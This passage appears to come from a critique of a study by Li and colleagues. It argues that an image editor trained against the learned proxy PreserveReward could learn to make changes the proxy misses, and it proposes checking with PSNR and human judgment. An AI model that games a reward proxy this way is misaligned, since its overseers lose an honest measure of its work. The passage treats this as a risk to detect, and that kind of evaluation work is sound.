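PreserveReward is itself a learned proxy, and its rankings differ from people's on 15% to 19% of pairs. An editor trained on it for long enough might learn to make changes that PreserveReward doesn't detect. Li and colleagues don't report how preservation changes during training, so it isn't clear when this would begin. Developers could check by measuring PSNR outside the edit at several stages of training and asking people to judge the edits where PSNR and PreserveReward differ. PSNR would wrongly count some shadows as damage, but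 it wouldn't miss the same changes as PreserveReward.
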